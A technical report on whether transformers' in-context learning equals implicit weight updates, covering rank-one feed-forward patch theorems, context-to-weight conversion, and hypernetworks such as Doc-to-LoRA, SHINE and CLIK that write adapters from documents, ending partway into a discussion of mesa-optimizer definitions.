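A transformer block passes the output of its attention layer to a small feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a matrix *W*. Suppose attention outputs *a* when the block reads the query token alone, and *a* + *d* when it also reads a context. To reproduce the context's effect on the network without the context, we need a changed matrix that turns *a* into *W*(*a* + *d*). This change works:

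$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + Wd\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = W(a+d)$$

The change has rank one, meaning that every row of it is a multiple of the same vector, here *a*.

If *W* = [2 1], *a* = (1, 0) and *d* = (0, 1), the first step of the network gives 2 without the context and 3 with it. Since *Wd* = 1, the patch is [1 0]. Adding the patch to *W* gives [3 1], which produces 3 from the query alone.

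Any patch of the form [1 *c*] also gives 3 here, because the second entry of *a* is zero. The formula gives the patch with the smallest sum of squared entries. In general, two valid patches differ by a matrix that sends *a* to zero, so the rows of that matrix are orthogonal to *a*. The formula's rows are all multiples of *a*, so adding anything orthogonal to them can only increase the sum of squares. The formula works only if *a* is nonzero, because no matrix can turn a zero vector into anything else.

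Take a second query with *a* = (0, 1), which the context again shifts by (0, 1). With the context, the output is 2. The patched matrix gives 1, the same as the original matrix without context. The patch has no effect on inputs orthogonal to the one it was made for, so it doesn't reproduce the context's effect on this query.

The larger patch [1 1] works for both queries, since the patched matrix [3 2] gives 3 for the first and 2 for the second. But for a third query with *a* = (1, 1) and the same shift, the context gives 4 and [3 2] gives 5. In this example the context adds 1 to every output, and no matrix can do that for all inputs, because a matrix always maps zero to zero.

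Real blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output to the output of the feed-forward network. The shift *d* therefore also reaches the block's output directly, and Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding *d* to the network's final bias. In a stack of blocks, they adjust the first block so that its output without the context matches its output with it. This gives the second block the right input, and they repeat the process for each later block.

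The model still has to read the context, because finding *d* requires running the attention layer both with the context and without it. Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit because the hardware never performs the patched computation, though it would give the same output as the real one.

### Tokens as gradient steps

If we add the context's tokens one at a time and work out the patch after each, we get a sequence of matrices that starts at the original $W_0$. Dherin and colleagues show that each change in this sequence is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$. They write the loss as a matrix trace, which is the same as

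$$L_i(W) = -\langle Wa,\, u_i\rangle, \qquad u_i = W_0\,(\text{shift in the attention output when token } i+1 \text{ arrives})$$

This is the dot-product loss of linear attention, with *a* as the key and $u_i$ as the value.

Suppose the shift in the worked example came from one token, and a second token then moves the attention output from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). The result of the network's first step goes from 2 to 3 to 2.5, and the matrices are [2 1], [3 1] and [2.5 1]. If $w_1$ is the first entry of the matrix, the loss for the first token is $-w_1$, which falls as $w_1$ grows, and the loss for the second is $0.5w_1$, which rises.

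So the loss changes with each token. That alone doesn't rule out gradient descent, because stochastic gradient descent also uses a new loss for each example. But in ordinary training, each loss applies the same formula to new data, and we can write it down before taking the step. Here we have to know how far the token moved the output before we can write down a loss with that slope. Any sequence of numbers can be described as gradient descent in this way. For example, if a bank balance grows by 50, we can describe the change as a gradient step on the loss "−50 × balance".

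Dherin and colleagues concede the algebraic point in a remark, but say the gradient is meaningful because it measures how each extra token changes the attention output. That is a reasonable quantity to study, but it doesn't supply an objective.

The path of the weights isn't unique either. Dherin and colleagues derive a second one for the same forward pass by absorbing tokens from the front of the prompt while the rest stay in the context. Suppose the second token on its own would shift the attention output to (1, −0.5). The matrices are then [2 1], [2.8 0.6] and [2.5 0.6]. The last matrix again gives 2.5 for the query, but it differs from the last matrix of the first path. Both paths describe the same run of the model, and nothing in the model gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

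A recognizable objective appears in one special case. When linear attention is followed by a single linear layer and the weights are suitably chosen, the steps add up to exactly one batch gradient step on the squared error. This construction is close to Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues. The squared error comes from the choice of weights, and the general theorem also holds for weights that produce no such objective.

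### Experiments on the implicit updates

The experiments use regression problems with two-entry inputs and, in most cases, 100 examples per prompt. In a ten-layer transformer, replacing the context with weight patches changed the outputs by about one part in a million. The proof already shows that the outputs are equal in exact arithmetic, so this result adds only that rounding errors don't spoil the equivalence in a deep network.

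In a second experiment, Dherin and colleagues compared the patches with real fine-tuning. They took a pretrained one-layer transformer and trained its feed-forward matrix on the prompt's examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. Test loss fell similarly under both methods, and the updates pointed in similar directions. The falling loss is weak evidence that the patches act like fine-tuning, because they reproduce the transformer's own predictions by construction, and this transformer had already learned to do regression from its prompt. The similar directions are better evidence, since the theorem doesn't imply them. But the comparison used a trained model, and in the earlier dispute over GPT models, Deutch and colleagues found that untrained models could score about as well on similarity measures.

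The third experiment replaced attention with a recurrent layer of comparable size. With attention, the change each new token made to the patch shrank smoothly towards zero. With the recurrent layer, the changes stayed erratic, which Dherin and colleagues suggest explains why such networks are worse at in-context learning. Part of the difference could have a simpler cause, which is that softmax attention takes a weighted average. The hundredth example typically gets about a hundredth of the weight, so it can't move the output far, whether or not the layer has learned anything.

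### Other positions and modern blocks

In December 2025, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour) extended the result to every token position, every block, and the placement of layer normalization that most language models use. Its general formula needs only two vectors, the input that the feed-forward network originally received and the nonzero input that it receives now. These can come from different tokens, so with the right patch, a block that reads only the final query reproduces its output at any earlier position. A patch can therefore reproduce the effect of changing the input token as well as the effect of adding context, and a block reading "cat" could give the output for "dog".

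They checked the equality on five-layer transformers trained on regression, and each position needed its own patch. They also compared the directions of the patches, which the theorem does not determine. The pattern of similarities between patches at different positions looked much the same from block to block, but the patches for the last token showed no consistent relation across blocks.

Models such as Google's Gemma lack the final bias that absorbed *d* in the original proof. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2026, first released November 2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues instead add *d* by changing the trained scales that multiply each entry of the feed-forward network's normalized output. Before this change, rank-one patches to the network's two input matrices reproduce its internal values. Changing the scales requires dividing each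 entry of *d* by the corresponding entry of the normalized output, so the method fails if an entry of the normalized output is zero and becomes unstable if one is tiny.

The instability appeared when Goldwaser and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B. They asked the model for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, then had a patched copy predict the same reply without the prompt. They computed new patches for every token to account for both the prompt and the reply so far. The copy chose the same token every time with 32-bit numbers, but only 87.5% of the time with a common 16-bit format. Moving most of the correction out of the scales and into a matrix raised the 16-bit agreement to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon-7B, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

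The theorem can fail if a block normalizes its output and has no adjustable scale. The output then has a maximum length, and no patch can make up for a larger shift in attention. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real-world architecture has this design. The failure depends on the range of outputs a block can produce, not on whether the block learns.

### Converted weights that serve later queries

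Linear attention allows a much more useful conversion. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for a single weight change that would replace a context for every later input. Changing the query, key and value matrices can't do this in general, because an all-zero input makes the sum of key-value products zero whatever those matrices contain, while the context's contribution to the sum usually isn't zero. So they added a new weight, a constant matrix equal to that contribution.

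In the regression example from the earlier sections, that sum is the memory (3, 2). A layer that starts with (3, 2) and reads no examples predicts 7 for the query (1, 2) and 3 for (1, 0), the same as a layer that has read the examples. It also stays correct if more examples follow, because they add to the memory in the same way. Chen and colleagues note that the conversion amounts to changing the starting state of a recurrent network.

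The conversion runs the context through a deep model once and saves the sum at every attention layer. Later tokens must not influence earlier ones, or the context's keys and values would change with each new input. The conversion also has to correct for the shift in token positions and for any normalization.

On a task where a 12-layer model had to repeat letter pairings from its context, accuracy was 99.95% with the context, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% after conversion. For GPT-2, which uses softmax, the conversion was only approximate, reducing the relative error in the model's output scores from 16.56% to 9.17%. After conversion of a sentence about Bill Gates's birthplace, the model completed "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, while the unconverted model named a cryptocurrency exchange.

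Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this work, because the feed-forward weights in a standard transformer can exactly reproduce the effect of a context, while the attention weights can't. But they allow a different patch to the weights for each query, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted one change that works for every query. Even with linear attention, the feed-forward patch depends on the query, although the memory it is computed from doesn't.

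In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried to make the feed-forward patches reusable by fitting one patch to many tokens. They add the average shift as a vector and choose the matrix by least squares. For the three queries in the worked example, the best single matrix patch is [2/3 2/3], which gives 2.67, 1.67 and 4.33 where the context gives 3, 2 and 4, an error of 1/3 on each query.

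Their results for Gemma 3 1B show how much the compromise costs on different tasks:

| Task | Original model with the context | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply or add a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

Mazzawi and colleagues describe both the translation and capital-city results as highly comparable to full prompting, but that is hard to accept for the capitals. Dictionary lookups also got much worse when the questions were worded differently from the examples used to make the patch. Finding these patches takes an explicit optimizer, with batches, a learning rate and a penalty on large weights. It runs outside the model, before anyone uses the patch. A hypernetwork can instead learn to write a reusable adapter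 directly.

### Why weight change is not a criterion

The rule that a system learns if its weights change, and merely computes if they don't, excludes almost nothing if a description in terms of changing weights is enough. The theorem covers any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. For example, a layer could output (1, 1) if the prompt contains a comma and (1, 0) if it doesn't. In the worked example, a comma would then "update" [2 1] to [3 1] by a gradient step on a loss, although the layer has learned nothing from the comma.

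We could require that the hardware overwrite some weights. This excludes the comma detector, but it makes the answer depend on what we label a weight. The memory (3, 2) counts as a temporary state while a linear attention layer is reading, and as a weight once an engineer saves it in the model's file, even though every later output is the same. Weights can also change without any learning, as when someone adds random noise to them or reorders the neurons.

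A better requirement is that the change must work for every later query, not just the one it was made for. The memory (3, 2) meets this requirement, but the patch [1 0] does not, because it has no effect on the query with *a* = (0, 1). However, a phone book with a new entry also meets it, because the requirement only tests whether a system retains information. A system can do that without comparing candidates or correcting errors, as additive linear attention does.

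The theorem also holds in only one direction. Each context corresponds to a weight change for a given query, but many weight changes correspond to no context, because the attention layer can produce only certain shifts, so the theorem doesn't make prompting equivalent to fine-tuning. It also doesn't count against the idea that some frozen transformers optimize, since a network whose layers carry out gradient descent has a rank-one patch for each query, as does the comma detector. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer executes such a learning algorithm. The patch formula takes *d* as given, so any difference between the gradient-descent network and the comma detector must be in how they compute *d* or in what their outputs achieve.

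## Hypernetworks that write adapter weights in one pass

In the last section, an optimizer ran separately for each task to produce the reusable patches for Gemma. With a hypernetwork, the optimization happens in advance, during training. Ha, Dai and Le used the name "hypernetwork" in 2016, and several groups have since trained hypernetworks to read a text and write a low-rank adapter for a language model. A trained hypernetwork writes the adapter for a new text in a single pass, with no gradient steps. Whether that pass counts as optimizing depends partly on how close the adapter comes to what gradient descent would have found, and partly on what the hypernetwork computes during the pass.

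### From a document to an adapter

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built such a hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose own weights stay frozen. Suppose the document is a company's travel policy. Gemma reads it once, and the system keeps the activations of every token at every layer. For each layer, the hypernetwork has eight vectors, which start out the same for every document. In eight rounds of attention, the vectors gather information from the policy's activations at that layer. Each finished vector becomes one row of a wide matrix $A_l$ and one column of a tall matrix $B_l$, and the layer's weights change from $W_l$ to

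$$W_l' = W_l + \alpha_l B_l A_l$$

where $\alpha_l$ is a learned scale. Only one matrix per layer changes, the last one in the feed-forward network. The user can now delete the policy and ask what the hotel limit is, and the adapted Gemma answers from the question alone.

Leaving out the scale, the adapter adds this to the matrix's output for an input *x*:

$$BAx = \sum_{j=1}^{8} b_j\,(a_j\cdot x)$$

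This is also linear attention, with the rows $a_j$ as keys, the columns $b_j$ as values and *x* as the query. So the hypernetwork compresses the document into eight key-value pairs per layer, whereas putting the document in the prompt would produce one pair per token. It splits long documents into chunks and stacks the pairs from all of them, which is equivalent to adding the chunks' matrices.

### One loss, minimized in two ways

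Context distillation defines what the adapter should achieve. The teacher is Gemma with the document in its prompt, and the student is Gemma with the adapter and no document. For a document *c*, the loss of an adapter Δ is

$$L_c(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta+\Delta}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is a question about the document, *y* is an answer sampled from the teacher, and θ stands for Gemma's frozen weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives one answer 90% and another 10%, while the student gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero only when they agree.

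Ordinary context distillation takes one document and adjusts the adapter by gradient descent. Charakorn and colleagues instead adjust the hypernetwork's weights φ over many documents:

$$\text{per document: } \min_{\Delta} L_c(\Delta) \qquad\qquad \text{hypernetwork: } \min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[L_c(H_\phi(c))\big]$$

$H_\phi(c)$ is the adapter the hypernetwork writes for $c$. The loss is the same in both cases. During training, gradients pass through the generated adapter into $\phi$. After training, $\phi$ stays fixed.

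This is amortized optimization, which trains one network to output approximate solutions to many optimization problems, spreading the training compute over all of them. Training took about five days on eight processors, or 960 processor-hours. Distilling one short passage with 100 questions took over ten minutes on one processor of the same type, so training used as much processor time as roughly 5,500 such runs, not counting the preparation of about 3.2 million training texts.

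The amortization gap is the loss left over compared with optimizing for that document alone:

$$G(c) = L_c(H_\phi(c)) - \min_{\Delta} L_c(\Delta)$$

The minimum is over adapters of the same size. For example, the weight-writing program from the start of this report output a weight of 1 for two examples that a weight of 2 fits exactly. The squared-error loss is 1.25 at a weight of 1 and zero at a weight of 2, so the gap is 1.25. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good adapter, because even the best one of that size might lose much of the document.

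### Doc-to-LoRA against gradient descent

On 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Charakorn and colleagues compared their hypernetwork with distillation runs that trained an adapter of the same rank. They scored answers by word overlap with the reference answer and reported each method's score as a share of Gemma's score with the passage in its prompt.

| Method | Score relative to the prompt | Time per passage |
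|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 8.8 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 s |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 s |
| Distillation on 50 generated questions | 60.1% | 312 s |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 s |

The hypernetwork beat the optimization it was trained to imitate because these runs didn't find the best possible adapter. This doesn't make the gap negative, since the gap compares the hypernetwork with that best adapter. Each run fitted a limited set of generated questions and was then tested on different ones. The hypernetwork had seen only about ten questions per text, but across millions of texts, and Charakorn and colleagues suggest that it learned to imitate distillation on far more questions than any one run could use. They expect ordinary distillation to do better than the hypernetwork when given hundreds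 or thousands of questions per document.

The top row uses a new adapter for every test question, much like the query-specific patches in the last section. A single adapter for the whole passage might not do as well on every question, so the top row doesn't show the best possible adapter either. The 12-point difference between the first two rows therefore doesn't measure the amortization gap, and the other rows are too weak a reference to measure it.

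Charakorn and colleagues also offer a less favorable explanation: the hypernetwork may have learned to write adapters that make Gemma treat every question as if it were about the document. To test this, they replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." Gemma scored 0.201 with that sentence in its prompt and 0.211 after distillation on it, but only 0.096 with the adapter generated from it. All the training questions were about the text that came with them, so the hypernetwork never had to learn to preserve Gemma's answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues suggest adding such questions to the training data.

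Some of the training data came from SQuAD itself, which could have inflated the results, but the relative score on SQuAD rose slightly, from 81.4% to 83.8%, when the researchers removed all such question-answering data. The relative score on DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting and arithmetic, fell from 65.5% to 57.4%. The advantage in speed and memory is much clearer. On the full SQuAD test, writing an adapter took under a second and used less than 2 GB of extra memory, while distillation on generated questions took over 100 seconds and used more than 40 GB.

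### Other generators

Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system from the same group, writes adapters from descriptions of tasks. Its developers trained the released version on fine-tuning datasets, and Charakorn and colleagues found that it didn't store documents effectively. Generative Adapter, also from 2025, writes adapters from documents. It first learns to predict text and then to reproduce reference answers, so it has no teacher that reads the document.

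*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds 148 learned memory tokens after the document. (This is a different group from the one behind the linear-attention theorem for TTT layers.) The language model, with its own small trained adapter, processes the document and the tokens together. A four-layer transformer then exchanges information between the memory tokens' activations, within and across the language model's layers, and its outputs become the new adapter's weights. The researchers first trained SHINE on about six billion tokens to reproduce and continue texts, then trained it to answer questions.

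CLIK, described in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reverses this arrangement. It represents the unfinished adapter as a grid of tokens, each standing for a block of weights. These tokens exchange information with one another and read a learned mixture of the document's activations from all layers.

| System | Input | How it forms the adapter | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
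| Text-to-LoRA | Task description | A small network writes the weights in segments | Reference text |
| Generative Adapter | Document activations | Each layer's adapter depends only on that layer and those below | Reference text and answers |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Document activations | Learned vectors read each layer separately | Teacher's probabilities |
| SHINE | Activations of memory tokens | A transformer mixes tokens and layers | The document, then reference answers |
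| CLIK | A mixture of activations from all layers | Blocks of weights exchange information | Teacher's probabilities |

Liu and colleagues compared SHINE with per-document fine-tuning on multi-question conversations about web passages, using Qwen3-8B as the language model. On F1, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, the model scored 23.2 without the passage and 69.4 with it in the prompt. SHINE reached 55.6 after 0.3 seconds of preparation, and fine-tuning reached 33.0 after 29.3 seconds. As with Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork beat fine-tuning on a small budget, here only five conversations per passage, and the fine-tuned weights may not have been close to the optimum.

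Which generator scores higher depends heavily on the test. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Generative Adapter beat SHINE on SQuAD by 70.3 to 63.6, while the prompted model scored 86.8. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several passages, SHINE beat Generative Adapter by 59.0 to 40.8, while the prompted model scored 68.7. On another multi-passage dataset, SHINE beat the prompted model by 60.2 to 48.7. An adapter can't contain more of the document than the document itself, so the most likely reason for this last result is that SHINE's training on question answering also taught it the expected answer style.

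Answer style affects Generative Adapter's scores too. When Charakorn and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its F1 was higher than Doc-to-LoRA's (0.632 against 0.515) because its answers were shorter. But its recall was lower (0.643 against 0.835), meaning it included less of the reference answers.

Zhong and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, retraining Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with the same language model (Qwen3-4B), training texts and adapter size as CLIK. Their main results compare the generators with prompting but not with per-document fine-tuning. The resource use below is for a document of 2,048 tokens, and the invented facts come from passages about fictional people and places.

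| How the model gets the document | Average F1 on six datasets | Accuracy on invented facts | Preparation time | Storage per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with saved keys and values | 50.4 | 91.4% | 182 ms | 288 MiB |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 67.4% | 427 ms | 40.5 MiB |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 54.6% | 259 ms | 40.5 MiB |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 44.9% | 282 ms | 40.5 MiB |
| No document | 16.8 | 1.3% | none | none |

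Doc-to-LoRA's F1 is lower than that of a model that never saw the document, although its accuracy on invented facts is far higher. The test instructions were to give only the answer, but the retrained Doc-to-LoRA wrote long answers. On SQuAD its recall was nearly as high as CLIK's (79.1% against 81.7%), but its precision was about half (20.2% against 39.4%). The retraining may be part of the reason, because the original Doc-to-LoRA was trained on questions with instructions such as to answer without explanation, and Zhong and colleagues left such instructions out for all the systems. The invented facts are therefore the better measure of what the adapters store, and the systems rank in the same order on them.

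Adapters are also only slightly faster than saving the prompt's keys and values, although speed is a common argument for them. The first word arrives after 3.5 milliseconds with an adapter and 3.7 with saved keys and values, which give far more accurate answers. Rereading the whole document for every question delays the first word to 185 milliseconds. The adapter's main advantage over saved keys and values is that it takes up a seventh of the space, which lets a server handle many users' documents at once. With 32 different documents in a batch, adapters produced about 60% more text per second.

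### Which grade of sameness

These hypernetworks are trained to meet the middle grade, in which the adapted model gives close to the same output as the prompted one on typical questions. Nobody claims that they compute the same function as distillation. That claim would be hard to state, because the result of a distillation run depends on which questions it uses and when it stops, so there is no single function to match.

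Zhong and colleagues tested this with pairs of documents that differed in one invented fact. They asked the same question about both documents and counted how often the model answered correctly for both. It did so 88.6% of the time with the document in the prompt, 56.3% with CLIK, 34.9% with SHINE and 22.8% with Doc-to-LoRA. With the adapters, the model almost never gave the other document's fact, so the adapters do depend on the document, but they lose a good deal of what the prompt would provide. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, the model followed the passage 56.1% of the time with CLIK, against 84.7% with the passage in the prompt.

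These tests compare generated adapters with prompts. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead compared the weights of generated adapters with those of fine-tuned ones. They collected adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE for 500 SQuAD passages, and fine-tuned other adapters on the same passages. They measured each adapter's size by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the similarity of two adapters by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

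| Adapters | Average norm | Average cosine between documents |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 2 2B | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Fine-tuned on text, Gemma 2 2B | 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuned on questions, Gemma 2 2B | 3.5 | 0.014 |
| SHINE, Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Fine-tuned on text, Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Fine-tuned on questions, Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 |

The fine-tuned adapters for different passages are nearly unrelated, while SHINE writes almost the same large adapter every time and encodes the document in small variations on it. CLIK's adapter is similarly split between a largely shared part and a document-specific part. When Zhong and colleagues replaced two of its three kinds of weight update with those written for another document, CLIK's SQuAD score fell only from 46.3 to 40.5. Removing the same updates altogether lowered it to 13.2, so the rest of the adapter needs them even though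 they hardly depend on the document.

That finding led to a smaller version, CLIK-B, which learns most of the adapter once for all documents. For each new document, it writes only one of the third update's two factors, the one that supplies the values in the key-value formula above. It averages 26.4 on the six datasets, against 30.0 for the full system, but generates only a fourteenth as many numbers. CLIK-B resembles a fast-weight memory with permanent keys, where the hypernetwork writes all the values at once.

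The geometry shows that hypernetworks produce different weights from these fine-tuning runs. The resulting models may still behave similarly, since quite different changes to a large matrix can have similar effects on the inputs it usually receives. Yang and colleagues also trained the controls on different objectives, predicting the passage or the reference answers, whereas Doc-to-LoRA imitates distillation from a teacher. Distilled adapters might have a large shared part too, and until someone measures them, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from writing the weights in one pass.

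The shared part does have a practical effect when a model needs several documents at once. If *N* adapters each have norm 1 and the cosine between any two is *c*, their sum has norm

$$\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\,c}$$

For ten unrelated adapters, this is 3.2. It rises to 4.8 at Doc-to-LoRA's average cosine and 9.5 at SHINE's, because the part the adapters share is added ten times. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 F1 and SHINE 56.8 when each passage had its own adapter. When Yang and colleagues added up the adapters for ten passages, the scores fell to 0.6 and 0.0. Dividing the sum by ten raised them only to 18.6 and 24.7, so excess size is only part of the problem. Their own method, which combines the hypernetwork's internal vectors before they become weights, did slightly better, at 21.0 and 30.2.

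### Long documents, unfamiliar inputs and scale

Doc-to-LoRA was trained on texts of at most 2,344 tokens, but its best-known result is on much longer ones. In a "needle in a haystack" test, a sentence giving a four-digit number is hidden in filler text, and the model has to report the number. A version trained on texts of at most 256 tokens stayed close to perfect on texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma's context window. But the question was always the same, in training and in testing, so the adapter had to store only four digits.

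Real documents of up to 32,000 tokens are harder. On one dataset, Doc-to-LoRA kept 85.7% of the prompted model's score, against 74.5% for distillation on 25 generated questions. On two others it kept only 48.1% and 53.4%, and distillation beat it on the first with 52.8%. Distillation on the test question itself reached 104% and 94.5% on those two datasets. An adapter of this size can therefore hold the answer to any one question, but neither the hypernetwork nor distillation on other questions reliably produces such an adapter. With the Mistral model, no method of storing long documents in weights did much better than giving the model no document.

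SHINE, which was trained on at most 1,150 tokens at a time, declines sooner. When Liu and colleagues padded SQuAD passages with unrelated ones to an average of 2,000 tokens, SHINE's F1 fell from 63.6 to 37.5, while the prompted model's F1 fell only from 86.8 to 84.9.

Hypernetworks can sometimes handle kinds of input they weren't trained on. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version of Doc-to-LoRA on the text activations of a model that can also process images, and then gave it photographs. Using only the generated adapter, Gemma 2 2B, which can't process images, sorted the photographs into ten classes with 75% accuracy. Presumably the image model represents a picture of a church somewhat as it represents text about one, so the photographs produced activations similar to those the hypernetwork was trained on.

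Enlarging the hypernetworks did not close the gap in Zhong and colleagues' tests. Increasing their retrained Doc-to-LoRA from 0.89 to 1.01 billion parameters raised its average F1 from 13.6 to 13.7. Increasing SHINE from 0.48 to 1.00 billion raised its score from 21.2 to 25.3. This is slightly above the 23.7 of a CLIK half that size, but well below the 30.0 of the full CLIK, which has about as many parameters as the enlarged SHINE.

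Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, studied scale more systematically, but they trained hypernetworks to teach a model one large collection of facts rather than to adapt it to each new document. The loss followed a power law in each quantity they varied. Doubling either the hypernetwork's width or its depth cut the loss by about 6%, and doubling the size of the language model that receives the adapter cut it by about 14%.

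On questions like those in training, ordinary fine-tuning improved slightly faster with model size, cutting loss by about 16% per doubling. On reworded questions from unfamiliar subjects, the hypernetwork improved faster, by 7% per doubling, compared with 6% for a fine-tuned adapter and 5% for fine-tuning the whole model. Faster improvement doesn't imply a lower loss. For a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the fitted curves for familiar questions give losses of about 0.61 for the hypernetwork, 0.56 for the fine-tuned adapter and 0.47 for full fine-tuning.

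It is also unclear whether the comparison on unfamiliar questions is fair. Dhankhar and colleagues write that no method has access to the facts at test time, but they describe the adapters as conditioned on the injected facts at inference time. If the hypernetwork received the relevant fact along with each question, it would have an advantage on facts that the fine-tuned models had never seen. Size is a practical limit as well, since their largest hypernetwork had about 2.5 billion parameters, more than the 1.5 billion in the model it wrote adapters for.

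### Between one pass and a loop

A system can also combine a hypernetwork with gradients or repeated updates. MEND, a 2022 system that Dhankhar and colleagues describe, computes the ordinary gradient of the loss on a new fact, then uses a hypernetwork to transform that gradient into the weight change. MEND calculates only one gradient because this learned correction replaces the further steps that gradient descent would need.

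SHINE-R, a version of SHINE for long documents, runs in a loop without computing gradients. It reads a document in chunks and writes two adapters for each chunk. It stores one for answering questions and uses the other to change how the encoder reads the following chunks. The weights therefore change repeatedly as the system reads, but the procedure never measures how well the document has been stored so far. On a long-document version of HotpotQA, SHINE-R scored 32.7, against 27.0 with no document and 55.9 with the document in the prompt.

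Zhong and colleagues tried using CLIK to update an adapter during a conversation. After each exchange, they gave it the previous adapter and the new text, and it generated a replacement. The average SQuAD score over five turns was 25.2, far below the 46.3 that CLIK gets by writing one adapter and keeping it. However, von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer transformers, which had also been trained for a single use, kept reducing their loss for 50 repetitions once the updates were scaled down. A gradient step can be repeated because it takes in weights and returns better weights. CLIK had previously taken only text as input, and an adapter is a difficult input because many different pairs of matrices *A* and *B* have the same product. The result shows that CLIK didn't learn a general rule for improving adapters, which its training never required, but it leaves open what CLIK does within a single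 pass.

Charakorn and colleagues propose a simpler combination, in which the hypernetwork writes a first adapter and gradient descent then improves it. This would also be a good way to estimate the amortization gap. If many further steps on fresh questions barely lowered the loss, the hypernetwork's adapter would be close to at least a local optimum. If the loss fell a lot, the size of the drop would be a lower bound on the gap.

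### Gradient steps inside the pass

The word "pass" suggests a single leap from document to weights, but a hypernetwork made of attention layers has many steps inside it, and those steps could be gradient steps. Take the earlier example, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and targets 2 and 4. Suppose one of the hypernetwork's vectors holds the current draft of the weights together with a constant, $(w, 1)$. If each example has the key $(-x_i, y_i)$ and the value $x_i$, linear attention returns

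$$\sum_i x_i\,(y_i - w\cdot x_i)$$

which is exactly the downhill direction of the squared error. Adding half of it to the draft takes a gradient step of size 0.5. The first attention block moves the draft from (0, 0) to (3, 2), and the second moves it to (2, 1.5). For the query (1, 2), these weights predict 7 and then 5, as one and two gradient steps did before. After eight blocks, the number in Doc-to-LoRA, the prediction is about 5.86, close to the exact fit of 6. This hypernetwork writes its weights in one pass, and it also carries out eight steps of gradient descent.

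The construction shows only that such a hypernetwork is possible. Doc-to-LoRA uses softmax attention, and its task is very different from linear regression. To follow the gradient of the distillation loss, it would also need error signals that travel back from Gemma's output, but it writes each layer's adapter from activations that depend only on the layers below. SHINE lets information pass from deep layers to shallow ones, and Liu and colleagues write that this "mimics the backpropagation process", though they offer the comparison as an intuition.

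One of CLIK's experiments comes close to testing that intuition. Removing attention across layers lowered CLIK's average F1 from 30.0 to 27.6. But each block of weights still received the mixture of activations from all layers, so the experiment didn't cut shallow layers off from deep ones. Even if sharing information between layers helps, that wouldn't show that the information is a gradient. None of the experiments described here tests for gradient steps inside a hypernetwork. A researcher could test for them by turning the vectors into an adapter after every block and checking whether the document's loss falls each time, then corrupting the vectors after one block to see whether later blocks correct them.

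## Definitions that look inside the system

If that test found gradient steps inside a hypernetwork, this alone wouldn't make the network an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition. The network must also search internally through a space of candidates and score them with an explicitly represented objective. To be a mesa-optimizer, it must also have been found by training rather than built in by engineers.

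### Linear attention, clause by clause

The obvious search space for a linear attention layer is the set of possible weights for the linear model it imitates. In the running example (inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), targets 2 and 4, query (1, 2), step size 0.5), this is every pair of numbers. The layer computes the pair (3, 2) if it stores a memory, but it never computes a pair if it works directly from the scores. It outputs 7 either way, so the search space may exist only in our description of the layer.

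The layer hardly searches that space. Gradient descent doesn't compare candidates side by side either, but it gets feedback on its current candidate because each step depends on the errors the current weights make. A single step from zero weights needs no feedback because the targets already supply the errors.

The objective is the biggest problem. Consider a family of losses for a prediction *p* and a target *y*:

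$$\ell_c(p, y) = -py + c\,p^2$$

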